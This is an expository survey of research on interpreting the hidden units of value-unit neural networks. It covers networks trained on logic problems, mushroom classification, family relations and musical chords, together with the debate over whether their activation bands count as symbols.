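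Two uninterpreted units could be unimportant, or they could contribute in a way that the definitions miss. For example, a unit might respond to a relation among three bits, such as whether an odd number of them are on. Within each of the unit's bands, every bit would vary and no two bits would be always equal or always opposite, so the analysis would yield no definite features even though the unit followed an exact rule.

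None of the five steps alters the network, so the analysis cannot establish what removing a particular unit would do. In a later network of nine hidden value units trained on the same problems, Medler and colleagues found that one unit had no interpretable structure and that removing it caused no errors. That result fits the idea that uninterpretable units are unimportant, but it comes from a different network.

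The logic problems were also unusually well suited to interpreting bands individually. Piercey and Dawson (1999) wrote in *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks* that in other value unit networks, a single band rarely stood for a recognisable part of the problem, such as a connective. Researchers usually had to combine bands from several units to get a meaningful description.

Berkeley and colleagues also had the advantage of a complete set of problems, containing every one that the twelve forms and four letters could generate. The new words that Rosenberg ran through NETtalk were only a sample of English, and other words might have produced different activations. When Berkeley and colleagues found that all the problems in a band had the same connective, no other problem in the set could be an exception. They could also count the problems outside the band that had the same feature. These counts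 show that the features of unit 8 are sufficient and those of unit 3's highest band are not.

But the set is complete only for those twelve forms. Fourteen input units can represent 16,384 patterns, and the 576 problems are 3.5% of them. Some of the others are meaningless because the connective code 00 stands for nothing, but many are ordinary arguments. The bands were defined without these arguments, so an argument of a new form might produce an activation between two bands, or inside a band whose definite features it lacks.

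## Rules found in a network that classifies mushrooms, 1996 to 2000

In 1996 Dawson and Medler trained a network of value units to decide whether a mushroom is edible, and used the same band procedure as Berkeley and colleagues to work out how it did so. The rules were harder to guess in advance than those for the logic problems, which all come from twelve textbook forms. Berkeley and colleagues could therefore guess some of the logic rules before they made any plots.

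### Four hidden units

The data came from Jeffrey Schlimmer's 1987 dissertation and consist of hypothetical descriptions of 23 mushroom species from the *Agaricus* and *Lepiota* family, using 21 features such as odour, gill size and habitat. A species may grow in several habitats or have more than one odour, so there are 8,124 different descriptions. Of these, 4,208 describe edible mushrooms. The other 3,916 describe mushrooms that are poisonous or of unknown edibility, and the data set counts both as inedible.

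The network had four hidden units and one output unit, which had to give 1 for an edible mushroom and 0 for an inedible one. Dawson and Medler started with random weights between −1 and 1 and fixed μ, the centre of the bell curve, at 0 for all five units. After 108 sweeps through the data, the network classified every description correctly. Like the logic network, it had trained on the whole set, so its perfect score doesn't show how well it would classify unfamiliar mushrooms.

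All four hidden units had clear bands, and almost all of the bands had many definite features.

| Hidden unit | Mushrooms that activate it strongly |
|---|---|
| 0 | Certain edible mushrooms, which smell of almond or anise or have no odour |
| 1 | Inedible mushrooms with a foul odour |
| 2 | Several related classes, some edible and some poisonous, nearly all with free gills, one ring and no bruises |
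| 3 | Inedible mushrooms with a particular combination of gills, stalk, veil, spores and ring |

Only unit 1 is as easy to describe as the connective detector in the logic network. The mushrooms in the upper bands of unit 3 have free, closely spaced gills and a white veil, and neither the stalk above the ring nor the spore print is yellow. They also have either a pendant ring and no bruises, or bruises and another type of ring. This last condition is an exclusive-or of "pendant ring" and "bruises".

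Unit 2 is even harder to interpret. Its bands are labelled up to K, and band H contains two different groups of mushrooms. All the mushrooms in band H have free, narrow gills, a tapering stalk, a white veil and one ring. The bruised ones smell of almond or anise and have crowded gills, while the unbruised ones smell foul or musty and have gills that are close but not crowded. An almond or anise smell is a sign of an edible mushroom and a foul smell is a sign of a poisonous one, so band H alone does not show whether a mushroom is safe to eat.

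### Four combinations of bands

Dawson and Medler then looked at which combinations of bands the edible mushrooms produced. There were only four, where A is a unit's lowest band:

| Unit 0 | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Edible mushrooms | Share of all edible mushrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | A | 4,064 | 96.58% |
| C | A | H | A | 48 | 1.14% |
| D | A | J | A | 48 | 1.14% |
| D | A | K | A | 48 | 1.14% |

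Units 1, 2 and 3 respond mostly to features of poisonous mushrooms. The network classifies a mushroom as edible by default if it activates none of the four units, and it classifies nearly all edible mushrooms this way.

The default fails for 144 edible mushrooms because they activate unit 2 as strongly as some poisonous ones do. Band K of unit 2 contains both edible and poisonous mushrooms, but only the edible ones are also in band D of unit 0, so the network can use unit 0 to tell them apart. Dawson and Medler described this as an AND operation, in which a mushroom is edible if it is in a high band of both unit 0 and unit 2.

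The AND correctly describes which mushrooms the network accepts, but the output unit's arithmetic is a little different. Its μ is 0, so it gives 1 when its net input is 0. If all four hidden units are near 0, the net input is near 0 too, which explains the default. A mushroom that strongly activates only unit 2 has to move the net input far from 0, or the network would accept the poisonous ones. For the 144 edible mushrooms, unit 0 must therefore cancel the signal from unit 2. Weights of 1.5 from unit 0 and −1.5 from unit 2 (illustrative values, not the published ones) would have this effect:

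| Unit 0 | Unit 2 | Net input of the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The output is high when both units are active or both are inactive, whereas a true AND would be high only in the last row. If the units' signals cancel, unit 0 on its own would make the network reject a mushroom, even though it responds most strongly to edible ones. Band J of unit 2 supports the cancellation account. Dawson and Medler say that this band picks out edible mushrooms, so an AND should have no poisonous ones to exclude. But these mushrooms also activate unit 0, as they must for its signal to cancel the one from unit 2.

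The default also depends partly on the researchers' choices. They fixed μ at 0 and used 1 to mean "edible", which guaranteed that the network would classify as edible any mushroom that activated no hidden units. If they had used 1 to mean "inedible", the network would have classified such a mushroom as inedible, and the hidden units would have had to detect something else. The default is therefore not a discovery about mushrooms or about how people judge them.

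### The five-question procedure

Dawson and Medler compared the network with a procedure of five questions that also classifies all 8,124 descriptions correctly. Odour alone can be enough to classify a mushroom, since an almond or anise smell means that it is edible and a foul smell means that it is poisonous. A mushroom without an odour may have to pass all five questions, the last of which is about bruises. The odourless mushrooms in band D of unit 0 pass them all. The mushrooms in band B are nearly identical but have bruises, so they pass four questions and fail the fifth.

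The procedure therefore helped Dawson and Medler describe what unit 0 distinguishes, but the network does not go through the questions step by step, because all four hidden units respond to the whole description at once. The procedure accepts an almond-scented mushroom because of its odour, whereas the network accepts it because it activates none of the detectors, unless it is one of the 144 exceptions. Only those exceptions depend on unit 0, the one unit that responds specifically to edible mushrooms.

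The difference could matter for a mushroom outside the data set. A value unit's activation is near 0 for most net inputs, so an unfamiliar combination of features might well leave all four hidden units inactive, and the network would classify the mushroom as edible. The data set does the opposite and counts mushrooms of unknown edibility as inedible.

Kowalczyk, Ferrá and Gardiner had already derived rules from the same data by a different method. In *Discovering production rules with higher order neural networks* (1991), they trained networks whose inputs included combinations of features, then rounded the weights to obtain if-then rules. A data set this regular evidently allows several accurate sets of rules. The five-question procedure gives the same answer as Dawson and Medler's network for all 8,124 descriptions, so it would score perfectly on fidelity, the measure Craven and Shavlik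 used for their extracted trees. It would still be wrong about how the network produces its answers.

### "Not mere implementations"

No mushroom guide contains the network's four rules, just as no logic textbook contains the default rule that Berkeley and colleagues found for "or" arguments. *PDP networks can provide models that are not mere implementations* builds an argument on this kind of novelty. It is a reply to one half of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma, the half on which a network with structured representations is only a way of running a symbolic theory. The argument can be set out in four steps:

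1. A network is a mere implementation if the correct account of its steps is a symbolic theory that already exists.
2. Interpreting the hidden units reveals what a network's steps are.
3. In some networks those steps look symbolic but do not match any existing theory.
4. Such a network therefore provides a new cognitive theory, and nobody can dismiss it as a mere implementation.

Fodor and Pylyshyn could reject the first step. They never claimed that networks can only run theories that psychologists have already published. If a trained network follows rules that nobody had thought of, they could welcome the rules as a new symbolic theory and say that the network implements it. The 1997 argument works better against the weaker complaint that networks have nothing to add to psychology, because someone had to train and interpret the network to find the rules. It even helps Fodor and Pylyshyn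 a little, since it shows that a network can have what the article calls "a very classical appearance" without anyone putting rules into it.

The word "cognitive" in the fourth step is harder to justify. The four mushroom rules correctly describe how one network sorts mushrooms, but a cognitive theory has to be about people or animals. Coltheart, drawing on the psychologist Danny Latimer, writes that a successful simulation shows that a theory is sufficient to perform the task and complete, with no steps left vague. The network's rules are sufficient and complete, but so are the five questions. When two procedures can both do a task, finding out which one people use requires a case where the two predict different behaviour.

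Somebody who works through the five questions in order should take longer over an odourless mushroom than over a foul-smelling one, while the mushroom network's rules give no reason to expect a difference. Anyone who used the logic network's rule for modus ponens would overlook a wrong sign in the conclusion, but would never confuse modus ponens with affirming the consequent, since the rule checks which letter the second premise repeats. Bechtel's students typically confused the two, which is some evidence against the rule as an account of how beginners reason, though perhaps not of how experts do.

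Dawson and Medler did not test their rules on people. They hoped that detailed accounts of networks would inform other research, for example by suggesting experiments to psychologists. This modest aim fits the role that McCloskey had left open for networks in *Networks and Theories*. Goldsmith (1998) similarly called for a division of labour between the model and the modeller. On that view, the mushroom rules become a psychological theory only if a scientist proposes them as one, and then they need the same support as any other theory.

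Berkeley, who co-wrote the 1997 article, doubted elsewhere that trained networks achieve strong equivalence with people, which would require them to reach the same answers by the same steps. So a new rule set can count as a new theory in the sense of a new hypothesis. That is enough to rebut the charge that the network contributed nothing, but it does not yet give anyone a reason to believe that people think that way.

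A thesis from Dawson's laboratory shows what the missing work might look like. Willson (2001), in *Connectionist Models of Discrimination Learning*, also rejected the view that networks only implement existing theories, in this case theories of how animals learn which signals predict an outcome. But she compared her networks with behavioural data. If a network did not fit, she considered its limitations and those of the simulation, then tried other types of network until one fitted approximately. This procedure makes a good fit less impressive, because a researcher who can keep changing the network will probably find one that fits. But the animals' behaviour can still count against a particular network.

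### Putting a known theory into a network

A network that is clearly a mere implementation of a symbolic theory is a useful comparison for networks that may not be. In 2000 Dawson, Medler and colleagues published an experiment in which they set out to build one. They first used standard machine learning techniques to produce a decision tree, a symbolic theory of how to classify the 8,124 mushrooms. They then trained a network on the mushrooms using a method meant to build the tree into it. This method, extra output learning, adds output units to the network and trains it to produce additional outputs along with the answer the researchers want.

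The extra outputs can represent the reason for an answer. Suppose two mushrooms are edible, one because it smells of almond and the other because it has no odour and passes every further test. An ordinary network has to output 1 for both. If they produce the same hidden activations and the output is correct, there is no error to change the weights. Now suppose the network also has an output unit that should be 1 if a mushroom is edible because of its odour and 0 otherwise. Since the hidden activations are the same, this unit gives the same output for both mushrooms, perhaps 0.5, which is too low for the first and too high for the second. Backpropagation sends these opposite errors back to the hidden units. Because the two inputs differ in their odour bits, the weights from those bits change until the hidden units respond differently to the two mushrooms.

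With enough extra outputs of this kind, the network can get everything right only if its hidden units distinguish all the branches of the tree. The extra information is needed only in training, so a user can later ignore the extra output units. With extra input units, the user would have to supply values for every new mushroom.

Other researchers had used extra outputs as "hints" to make networks learn faster or generalise better. In *Network Analysis using Visualization and Singular Value Decomposition*, Carbonaro examined how extra outputs affected hidden units in a smaller task, where a network had to learn which examples belonged to a concept. He used a method closely related to principal component analysis to compare a network with extra outputs to one without them. He concluded that the extra outputs led the network to learn rules that separated the examples more sharply, without making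 it any worse at classifying them.

Dawson, Medler and colleagues interpreted the internal structure of their mushroom network and found that it mapped perfectly onto the decision tree. They also trained a second network on the same mushrooms without the extra outputs, and found that it had learned a different algorithm. This comparison matters because the data alone might have led any network to the tree, with or without the extra outputs.

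The perfect mapping is not very surprising, because the output units receive input only from the hidden units. If the extra outputs are correct for every mushroom, the hidden units must already distinguish whatever those outputs distinguish. A mapping between hidden activations and branches also leaves out the order of the tree's tests. A tree tests one feature and the result determines which feature it tests next, but a feedforward network with one hidden layer has no such sequence. The network may therefore contain the tree's conclusions and the reasons for them, but not its steps.

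The comparison with a single ordinary network is also fairly weak evidence about what caused the difference. Two mushroom networks might have differed even after the same kind of training, as Sejnowski and Rosenberg's networks did when they started from different random weights, so several networks of each type would have made a better test. Still, a network seems unlikely to match a particular tree perfectly by luck. The experiment also let the interpreters check what they found against an algorithm chosen in advance, which they could not do with the earlier networks.

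## The dispute over whether bands are symbols, 1997 to 2006

Band analysis seemed to offer a way to test whether a network contains symbols, the question behind Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma. In a 1997 conference talk that became a journal article in 2000, Berkeley argued that the logic network's activations might count as symbols. C. Darren Piercey and Dawson disagreed, although Dawson had helped interpret the network. The exchange continued until 2006.

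### Two tests for a symbol

Smolensky had defined subsymbols by comparing them with symbols, so Berkeley wanted to examine a network whose task was unmistakably symbolic, and logic was an obvious choice. Each dot in a density plot is the activity of one unit for one problem, which makes it a subsymbol by Smolensky's definition. In the plot for hidden unit 8, the connective detector, a dot's position also identifies the connective in the problem.

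Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon had proposed a broad test in 1993: "We call patterns symbols when they can designate or denote." Unit 8 passes it, because an activation near 0.82 denotes "not both" and one near 0.03 denotes "or". David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau called any pattern that denotes something a representation, and reserved "symbol" for those that also have "combinatorial power", meaning that they can join with others to form larger structures.

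Berkeley accepted that the activations fail this stricter test. The written word "or" can appear inside another expression, as in "if A or B, then C", but unit 8 has only one activation at a time, so it cannot represent both connectives in that sentence, or which one is inside the other.

Berkeley did not choose between the tests. He concluded that if something like Vera and Simon's test were right, symbols and subsymbols might differ less than people had supposed. He also wrote that the analysis gave suggestive evidence for a "prima facie case" that connectionist networks are symbolic systems. Unit 8 is weak evidence for that case, since Berkeley himself called it atypical. The lowest band of hidden unit 3 has no definite features, so it is hard to say what a dot in that band denotes.

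Vera and Simon's test also excludes very little. They argued that any pairing of a situation with an action can be written as an if-then rule, or as a set of rules if the situation is complicated. They even applied this view to ALVINN, Pomerleau's network for steering a vehicle from camera images. Touretzky and Pomerleau replied that ALVINN's hidden units were "tuned filters" whose features did not combine. A network that passes this test may still work quite differently from the programs that Newell and Simon had in mind.

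### Coarse coding

Piercey and Dawson replied in 1999 that Berkeley had looked only at what the bands represent and ignored how the network uses them. Their argument relies on coarse coding, in which each unit responds to a broad range of things and only a combination of units represents something precisely.

Suppose a light can appear at any of nine positions in a row. Unit X responds to positions 1 to 5, unit Y to positions 3 to 7, and unit Z to positions 5 to 9. Knowing only that one unit responded leaves five possible positions. But if all three respond, the light must be at position 5, the only one they share. If X and Y respond and Z does not, the light is at 3 or 4, and another overlapping unit could separate those two. Piercey and Dawson noted that this use of overlapping units is the generally accepted explanation of hyperacuity, the ability of a perceptual system to make finer distinctions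 than any of its parts can alone.

They trained a network of value units on a version of Hinton's family problem, with six family trees of the same shape instead of two. Each tree gave 52 questions, such as "Who is Victoria's father?", for a total of 312. Nine of the 21 input units described the person in the question: three for the family, one for sex, two for generation, and three to distinguish people of the same sex and generation. The other twelve each stood for a relationship. The network had six hidden units, and its nine output units described the answer in the same code as the first nine input units. After 2,734 sweeps, every output was within 0.1 of its target.

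All six hidden units had clear bands. Units 0 and 4 responded only to which family the question was about. The other four ignored the family and dealt with places in the tree. For the question about Victoria's father, they fell into these bands:

| Hidden unit | Band | Questions per tree | What the questions have in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 26 | They do not ask for an aunt or uncle |
| 2 | B | 2 | They ask for Victoria's father or mother |
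| 3 | D | 6 | They ask for a parent of Victoria or James, or for the husband or wife of one of James's parents |
| 5 | A | 26 | The answer is male |

No single band in the table identifies Victoria's father, Christopher, but he is the only person who fits all four. If the question is about Victoria's mother, only unit 5's activation falls in a different band, and the answer becomes Penelope.

The example is less coarse than it looks, because two of its four bands are enough to identify Christopher. The band in unit 2 leaves only Victoria's parents, and the band in unit 5 restricts the answer to males. Some bands are even more specific. Band E of unit 3, for example, contains only one question per tree, which asks for Victoria's brother, so it identifies Arthur on its own. Piercey and Dawson claimed only that most bands do not correspond to a particular person or relationship, and their results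 support that.

### What a band means to the output units

Piercey and Dawson also argued that a band can have a simple meaning for a researcher without having the same meaning for the rest of the network. The family detectors are the best example. Unit 0 has six bands, one for each family, so its activation identifies the family. Unit 4 has separate bands for families 1, 5 and 6, and one band for the other three. Piercey and Dawson wrote that if unit 0 were removed, unit 4 could not produce the right output for family 5 by itself, even though one of its bands means "family 5". They gave no error counts for removing unit 0, but the published bands show that the output units need both detectors.

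| Band of unit 0 | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Code for the family | 011 | 001 | 010 | 101 | 110 | 100 |

If the bands run from the lowest activation to the highest, as they did in the logic network, the output unit for the middle digit of the code has to be on for band A, off for band B, on for band C, and so on. But a value unit responds to only one range of net input. As the activation of unit 0 rises, its signal to the output unit moves steadily in one direction, so whatever the weight between them, the output can switch on only once, not the three times the code requires. The output unit therefore needs unit 4 as well, because the remaining hidden units carry no information about the family.

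A representation that needs two units can still be symbolic, just as the family's three-digit written code is symbolic even though one digit is not enough. For Piercey and Dawson, the important difference was in how the parts combine. A symbolic program can join expressions or take one apart, whereas an output unit adds up weighted signals and applies a bell curve to the total. They cited an example from Fodor and Pylyshyn: even if the concept of a cup consists of smaller features such as having a handle, that feature is not part of the concept in the way that the word "Mary" is part of the sentence "John loves Mary".

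### Removing units from the logic network

In 2001 Dawson and Piercey extended the argument to the logic network itself. They lesioned the network by disabling hidden units and examined the effect on its answers. They again argued that researchers understand a network's responses better by considering bands from several units together, and that what a band denotes to an observer can differ from what it denotes to the output units.

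A researcher can use unit 8's activation to identify "or", "if, then" and "not both" problems, but disabling the unit would mainly affect the "not both" problems. A common way to disable a unit is to set its activation to 0 for every problem. Unit 8's activation is already close to 0 for "or" and "if, then" problems, so this would change little for either. For "not both" problems, the activation would fall by 0.82.

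Berkeley repeated the lesions and replied in 2006. He found that the effects depended on the threshold function that Dawson and Piercey had used, and that they disappeared with one much closer to the function in the original studies. A threshold function turns graded outputs into definite answers, so changing it can change which outputs count as errors. Suppose an output unit should be on, and a lesion moves its net input 0.3 away from μ. Its activation falls from 1 to 0.75, which is still correct if the cut-off is 0.5. If a correct answer has to be at least 0.9, as it did when Piercey and Dawson trained the family network, the same output is an error.

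Berkeley's reply seriously weakens the evidence from the lesions, because an effect that disappears under another reasonable threshold is little evidence of how the network is organised. But the reply is not evidence that the bands are symbols. If a network can lose a connective detector and still answer correctly, other units probably carry information about the connective too, which would make the representation more distributed, as Dawson and Piercey had claimed. The reply also doesn't affect the argument from the family network, which is based on the contents of the bands and doesn't need a threshold.

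Medler and colleagues had meanwhile published lesion results for another value unit network trained on the logic problems. One of its hidden units detected "not both", and removing that unit made the network fail all 192 "not both" problems and no others. Another unit responded to both "if, then" and "not both". Without it, the network failed all 192 "if, then" problems but still solved every "not both" problem. A researcher who knew only the unit's bands might have expected errors on both kinds. This result supports Dawson and Piercey's point about observers. The errors are also too numerous and selective to dismiss easily as an effect of the threshold.

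By 2006, Berkeley had answered the lesion studies but had not shown that bands combine as symbols do. His claim did not require this, because he had said from the start that the activations pass only the broader test.

### Bechtel and Abrahamsen's objections

In the second edition of *Connectionism and the Mind* (2002), Bechtel and Abrahamsen welcomed the logic network's transparency but doubted that it contained a set of rules. Each hidden unit tended to respond to several aspects of a problem, and several units tended to respond to each aspect, such as the connective. They wrote that this arrangement may partly implement rules but is not itself a set of rules.

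There was at least one exception. Unit 7 was the only unit sensitive to whether the second proposition was negated, and it had the same activation either way in "if, then" problems. If "second proposition" means the second half of the first premise, the hidden layer would lack the information needed to compare the sign of the conclusion with the sign of the second letter, which would explain why the network's rule for modus ponens does not make that comparison.

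Bechtel and Abrahamsen also thought that networks usually only approximate rules, and that this can be an advantage. A network may be less brittle than a rule, and bands that nobody can interpret may help it in ways too subtle for a simple rule to capture. Both ideas are plausible, but the logic network provides little evidence for either, because it was trained on all 576 problems. Its rule for modus ponens had no exceptions among them, but may be only an approximation for other arguments.

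They objected to the bands themselves because the Gaussian activation function had induced them. This objection is more convincing for some units than for others. In the earlier illustration of unit 8, two weights gave net inputs of −1.06, −0.81 and 0.25 for the three connectives. A logistic unit with the same net inputs would have activations of 0.26, 0.31 and 0.56, so it would also have three bands, but closer together. Unit 7's middle band, however, seems to combine problems from opposite sides of the bell curve. A logistic unit with the same weights would give those problems different activations, so that band depends on the Gaussian function.

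These comparisons assume that a logistic unit would learn the same weights, which is unlikely. In Bechtel and Abrahamsen's logic network, the final weights were mostly between −10 and 10. With weights that large, many net inputs are far from zero, where the logistic curve is almost flat. For example, net inputs of 5 and 9 give activations of 0.993 and 0.9999, which look the same in a density plot. Bechtel and Abrahamsen therefore left open how the results for value units related to networks of ordinary logistic units.

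### Looking for bands in logistic units

Berkeley and Cengiz Gunay addressed that question in 2004 by applying band analysis to logistic units. Gunay had already written software for the procedure. *Banding Analysis* describes choosing bands by hand, which does not require a bell-shaped activation function. *Observing Hidden Unit Activations* describes an option to plot net inputs, which is especially useful for logistic units because it would separate the net inputs of 5 and 9 in the example above. The output units would still receive almost the same signal for both, so a band visible only in the net inputs may not affect the network's answers.

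Drawing the bands by hand is impractical in a network with many hidden units. Gunay (2000), in *k-Means Clustering Analysis*, offered an automatic method that groups inputs with similar activations across the whole hidden layer. The k-means algorithm starts with a chosen number of centres in the space of hidden activations. It assigns each input to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its inputs, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Each group corresponds to a range of activation in every hidden unit.

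A group found by k-means is weaker evidence than a band, because a band has empty space on either side, whereas k-means will divide even a smooth cloud of points into as many groups as the user requests. K-means also relies on distances between activation patterns, like the clustering Bullinaria had criticised. The researcher therefore has to judge the groups by whether their inputs share definite features, and preferably whether those features predict what happens when a unit is removed.

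Medler and colleagues made both checks on their logistic network for the logic problems. They grouped similar activation patterns, extracted the input features that each group shared, and compared these features with the effects of the lesions. Two hidden units had opposite effects on "or" and "not both" problems when each was removed. The unit needed for "or" problems detected "if, then" and "or", while the one needed for "not both" problems was specialised for "if, then" and "not both". The interpretations matched the pattern of errors, although they reported only one logistic network trained on this task.

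The logistic network depended more heavily on each of its nine units. Removing one caused an average of 194 errors in the 576 problems, compared with 121 in the value unit network. Medler and colleagues concluded that their networks were organised more by coarse coding than as separate modules, because several units contributed to solving each problem. Their conclusion agrees with Piercey and Dawson's and suggests that the dispute was about more than a peculiarity of value units.

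### Evidence and definitions

The two sides agreed about much of what the networks did. Piercey and Dawson accepted that the logic network's bands had simple interpretations, and Berkeley accepted that those bands lacked combinatorial power. They disagreed about whether the network was symbolic partly because they used the word "symbol" differently. Lesion experiments could not settle whether denoting something is enough to make a band a symbol.

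Berkeley also defined "subsymbolic" differently from Piercey and Dawson. For Berkeley, any activity of a single unit was a subsymbol, whatever it denoted. Piercey and Dawson wrote that in a subsymbolic network, the activations of individual hidden units do not represent features that a single symbol could represent. By that definition, unit 8 counts against calling the logic network subsymbolic. Piercey and Dawson avoided this conclusion by adding that how a network processes its contents also matters.

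Other parts of the dispute were about evidence. Researchers could find out how common units like unit 8 are by interpreting more networks, and Piercey and Dawson's family network was a useful start. Researchers could also test lesions with several thresholds and sets of starting weights. Testing for combinatorial power would require different problems from Bechtel and Abrahamsen's, because their fourteen input units have room for only one connective, so the logic network never had to represent one sentence inside another.

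## Networks trained on music and the Fourier structure found in them

Band analysis starts from a hidden unit's activations. In the networks that Dawson's laboratory trained on music, however, the weights formed regular patterns around the twelve notes of the octave, which often made them easier to interpret than the bands. The laboratory had been training networks to name chords for some years. Yaremchuk and Dawson (2008) reported in *Artificial Neural Networks that Classify Musical Chords* that the hidden units arranged the chords in a simple space that the output units could easily divide.

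Western music gives notes an octave apart the same name, which leaves twelve pitch-classes. Theorists number them from 0 for C to 11 for B, in steps of one semitone. After 11 the numbers start again at 0, as on a clock. A chord's type depends on the distances between its notes. C major contains C, E and G, or {0, 4, 7}. Moving every note up two semitones keeps those distances the same and gives {2, 6, 9}, which is D major.

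### Weights that repeat

Dawson's *Connectionist Representations of Tonal Music* (2018) describes a network that classifies triads, or three-note chords, as major, minor, diminished or augmented. The network has 28 input units, one for each key of a short piano keyboard, and it has four hidden value units and four output units. The 144 training examples covered all the triads of these types in three arrangements, and the network learned them in 576 sweeps.

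In one hidden unit, a pattern of weak negative, strong negative and strong positive weights repeated every three semitones along the keyboard. In two other hidden units, the weights repeated every four semitones. In the last unit, positive and negative weights alternated, except at one key that occurs in only one chord.

The notes that share a weight belong to what music theorists call an interval cycle, the set of notes reached by repeatedly moving the same distance along the keyboard. Steps of three semitones from C lead to D♯, F♯, A and back to C, and three such cycles cover all twelve pitch-classes. Steps of four semitones give four cycles of three notes each, such as C, E and G♯.

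If C, D♯, F♯ and A all have the same weight, replacing one with another does not change the hidden unit's net input, so the unit responds to them as if they were the same note. Dawson called interval cycles with this property "strange circles".

Individual hidden units in Dawson's trained networks treat notes as if they belonged to only three or four pitch-classes. The publisher's summary of Dawson's book says this of the networks themselves, but it is not true of a whole network. A unit with a three-semitone pattern distinguishes notes by their remainder after division by 3, and a unit with a four-semitone pattern by their remainder after division by 4. The two remainders together identify every pitch-class. For example, E (4) and G (7) both leave 1 when divided by 3, but they leave 0 and 3 when divided by 4.

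### Chords with four notes

A larger network in *Connectionist Representations of Tonal Music* had to recognise twelve types of four-note chord. It had one input unit for each pitch-class, seven hidden value units and twelve output units, and it learned all 144 chords after 7,236 sweeps.

Hidden unit 2 had weights of about 0.79, −0.07 and −0.50 for the three cycles of minor thirds (steps of three semitones), and its μ was −0.13. A major seventh chord takes two notes from one of these cycles and one from each of the others. If the two notes come from the −0.50 cycle, the net input is 0.79 − 0.07 − 1.00 = −0.28, and the activation is about 0.9. If they come from the −0.07 cycle, the activation is about 0.8. If they come from the 0.79 cycle, the net input is 1.01 and the activation is only 0.02.

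The unit therefore responded strongly to eight of the twelve major seventh chords. The other four strongly activated hidden unit 4, which grouped the notes similarly but gave the groups different weights.

Most of the hidden units had clear bands, but only four of the 31 bands contained a single type of chord, so the output units had to rely on coarse coding. In one example from the book, a chord produced the activations 0.14, 0.02, 0.01, 0.99, 0.32, 0.05 and 0.00. Each of the corresponding bands contained at least four types of chord, but only the added ninth appeared in all seven.

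The count of 31 is uncertain because the book describes five bands for hidden unit 6 in its detailed analysis but lists seven in its summary table. Examining the weights avoids the problem of choosing bands.

### The Fourier components of a chord

Brad Gersh of Princeton University suggested to Dawson's group that the weights might be related to Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern down into waves of different frequencies. Some music theorists already analysed chords this way. Component k of a chord is

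X(k) = Σ e^(−2πikn/12),

where the sum runs over the chord's notes n. Each note contributes an arrow of length 1, and neighbouring notes point k × 30 degrees apart. The component is the sum of the arrows. Its length is the component's magnitude and its direction is the phase. Component 0 only counts the notes, and components 7 to 11 mirror 5 to 1, so only components 1 to 6 matter here.

For component 3, neighbouring notes are 90 degrees apart. C contributes 1, C♯ contributes −i, D contributes −1, D♯ contributes i, and the pattern then repeats from E. In the C major triad, {0, 4, 7}, C and E each contribute 1 and G contributes i. The component is 2 + i, with a magnitude of √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24.

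Moving the whole chord up or down turns this arrow but does not change its length. The magnitudes therefore depend only on the type of chord:

| Triad on C | Notes | Component 3 | Magnitude | Component 4 | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 0, 4, 7 | 2 + i | 2.24 | −1.73i | 1.73 |
| Minor | 0, 3, 7 | 1 + 2i | 2.24 | 1.5 − 0.87i | 1.73 |
| Diminished | 0, 3, 6 | i | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Augmented | 0, 4, 8 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

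Major and minor triads have equal magnitudes because they are mirror images of each other, so only the phases can separate them.

Weights also have Fourier components, and the strange circles are examples of them. Any pattern of weights that repeats every three semitones is a constant plus a wave of component 4. A pattern that repeats every four semitones can contain only a constant and components 3 and 6. In both of the triad network's units with such a pattern, notes six semitones apart had opposite weights, which leaves only component 3. In a master's thesis from Dawson's laboratory, *Connectionism, Music and Fourier Phase Spaces*, Pérez (2022) concluded that the networks might be less alien to Western music theory than Dawson had expected.

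### How closely the weights matched

In 2020 Dawson and colleagues tested the idea on 60 networks of value units, 20 for each of three tasks. They compared each hidden unit's twelve weights with six "phase spaces", which the music theorist Jason Yust had used to analyse chords. Each phase space arranges the notes around a clock face according to one Fourier component. The heights of the notes on the clock face trace a wave, and rotating the clock face shifts the wave. They rotated each one to find where the heights correlated best with the weights.

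| Task | Training examples | Hidden units per network | Mean correlation with best component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the distance between two notes | 66 | 4 | 0.945 |
| Identify a scale's mode (one of seven) | 84 | 5 | 0.881 |
| Identify a triad's type | 48 | 3 | 0.92 |

Across all 240 hidden units, the correlation with each unit's best component averaged 0.91, and the correlation with its second best averaged only 0.28. Dawson and colleagues reported that the difference was highly significant, but the best of six correlations is always higher than the second best.

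A comparison with random weights is more informative. Any twelve weights can be written exactly as a constant plus the six components, so the squares of a unit's six correlations add up to 1. The best correlation can't be below 0.41, and for unrelated random weights it would average about 0.65. The average of 0.91 is still far above that, so the finding holds, and it is better supported than many of the laboratory's earlier findings, which often came from a single network.

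To test whether the bell-shaped activation function was responsible for the Fourier structure, Pérez trained 20 networks of logistic units to classify the 48 triads. These networks needed eight hidden units, while the value unit networks needed only three, although Pérez fixed the logistic units' biases at 0 and the value units could adjust μ. The best Fourier component had a mean correlation of 0.83 with the weights, and the next best had 0.35, so Fourier structure clearly does not require value units. However, the match was weaker and less consistent than with value units, and at least one hidden unit had a best correlation of only 0.49, which is close to the lowest possible value.

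### What a hidden unit's net input measures

Suppose a hidden unit's weights follow a single component, as a wave of height A. Its net input is then

net input = A × (magnitude of the chord's component) × cos(angle between the two phases).

If the weights are 1, 0, −1 and 0, repeated around the octave from C, the weights for the notes of C major (C, E and G) add up to 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. The formula also gives 2.24 × cos(26.6°) = 2. A logistic unit of this kind is most active when its phase matches the chord's. Pérez compared this to sympathetic vibration, in which one object starts to vibrate in response to another. Across all 7,680 pairs of a hidden unit and a triad, the similarity of their Fourier components correlated with the unit's activation at 0.69.

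Net input measures this similarity because multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products gives the same result, up to a constant factor, as doing so with their Fourier components. Perez and colleagues, in the published 2023 study, found this surprising, since a hidden unit computes neither its own Fourier structure nor the chord's. Net input would compare Fourier structures even if the weights were random, but training concentrates each unit's weights on one component.

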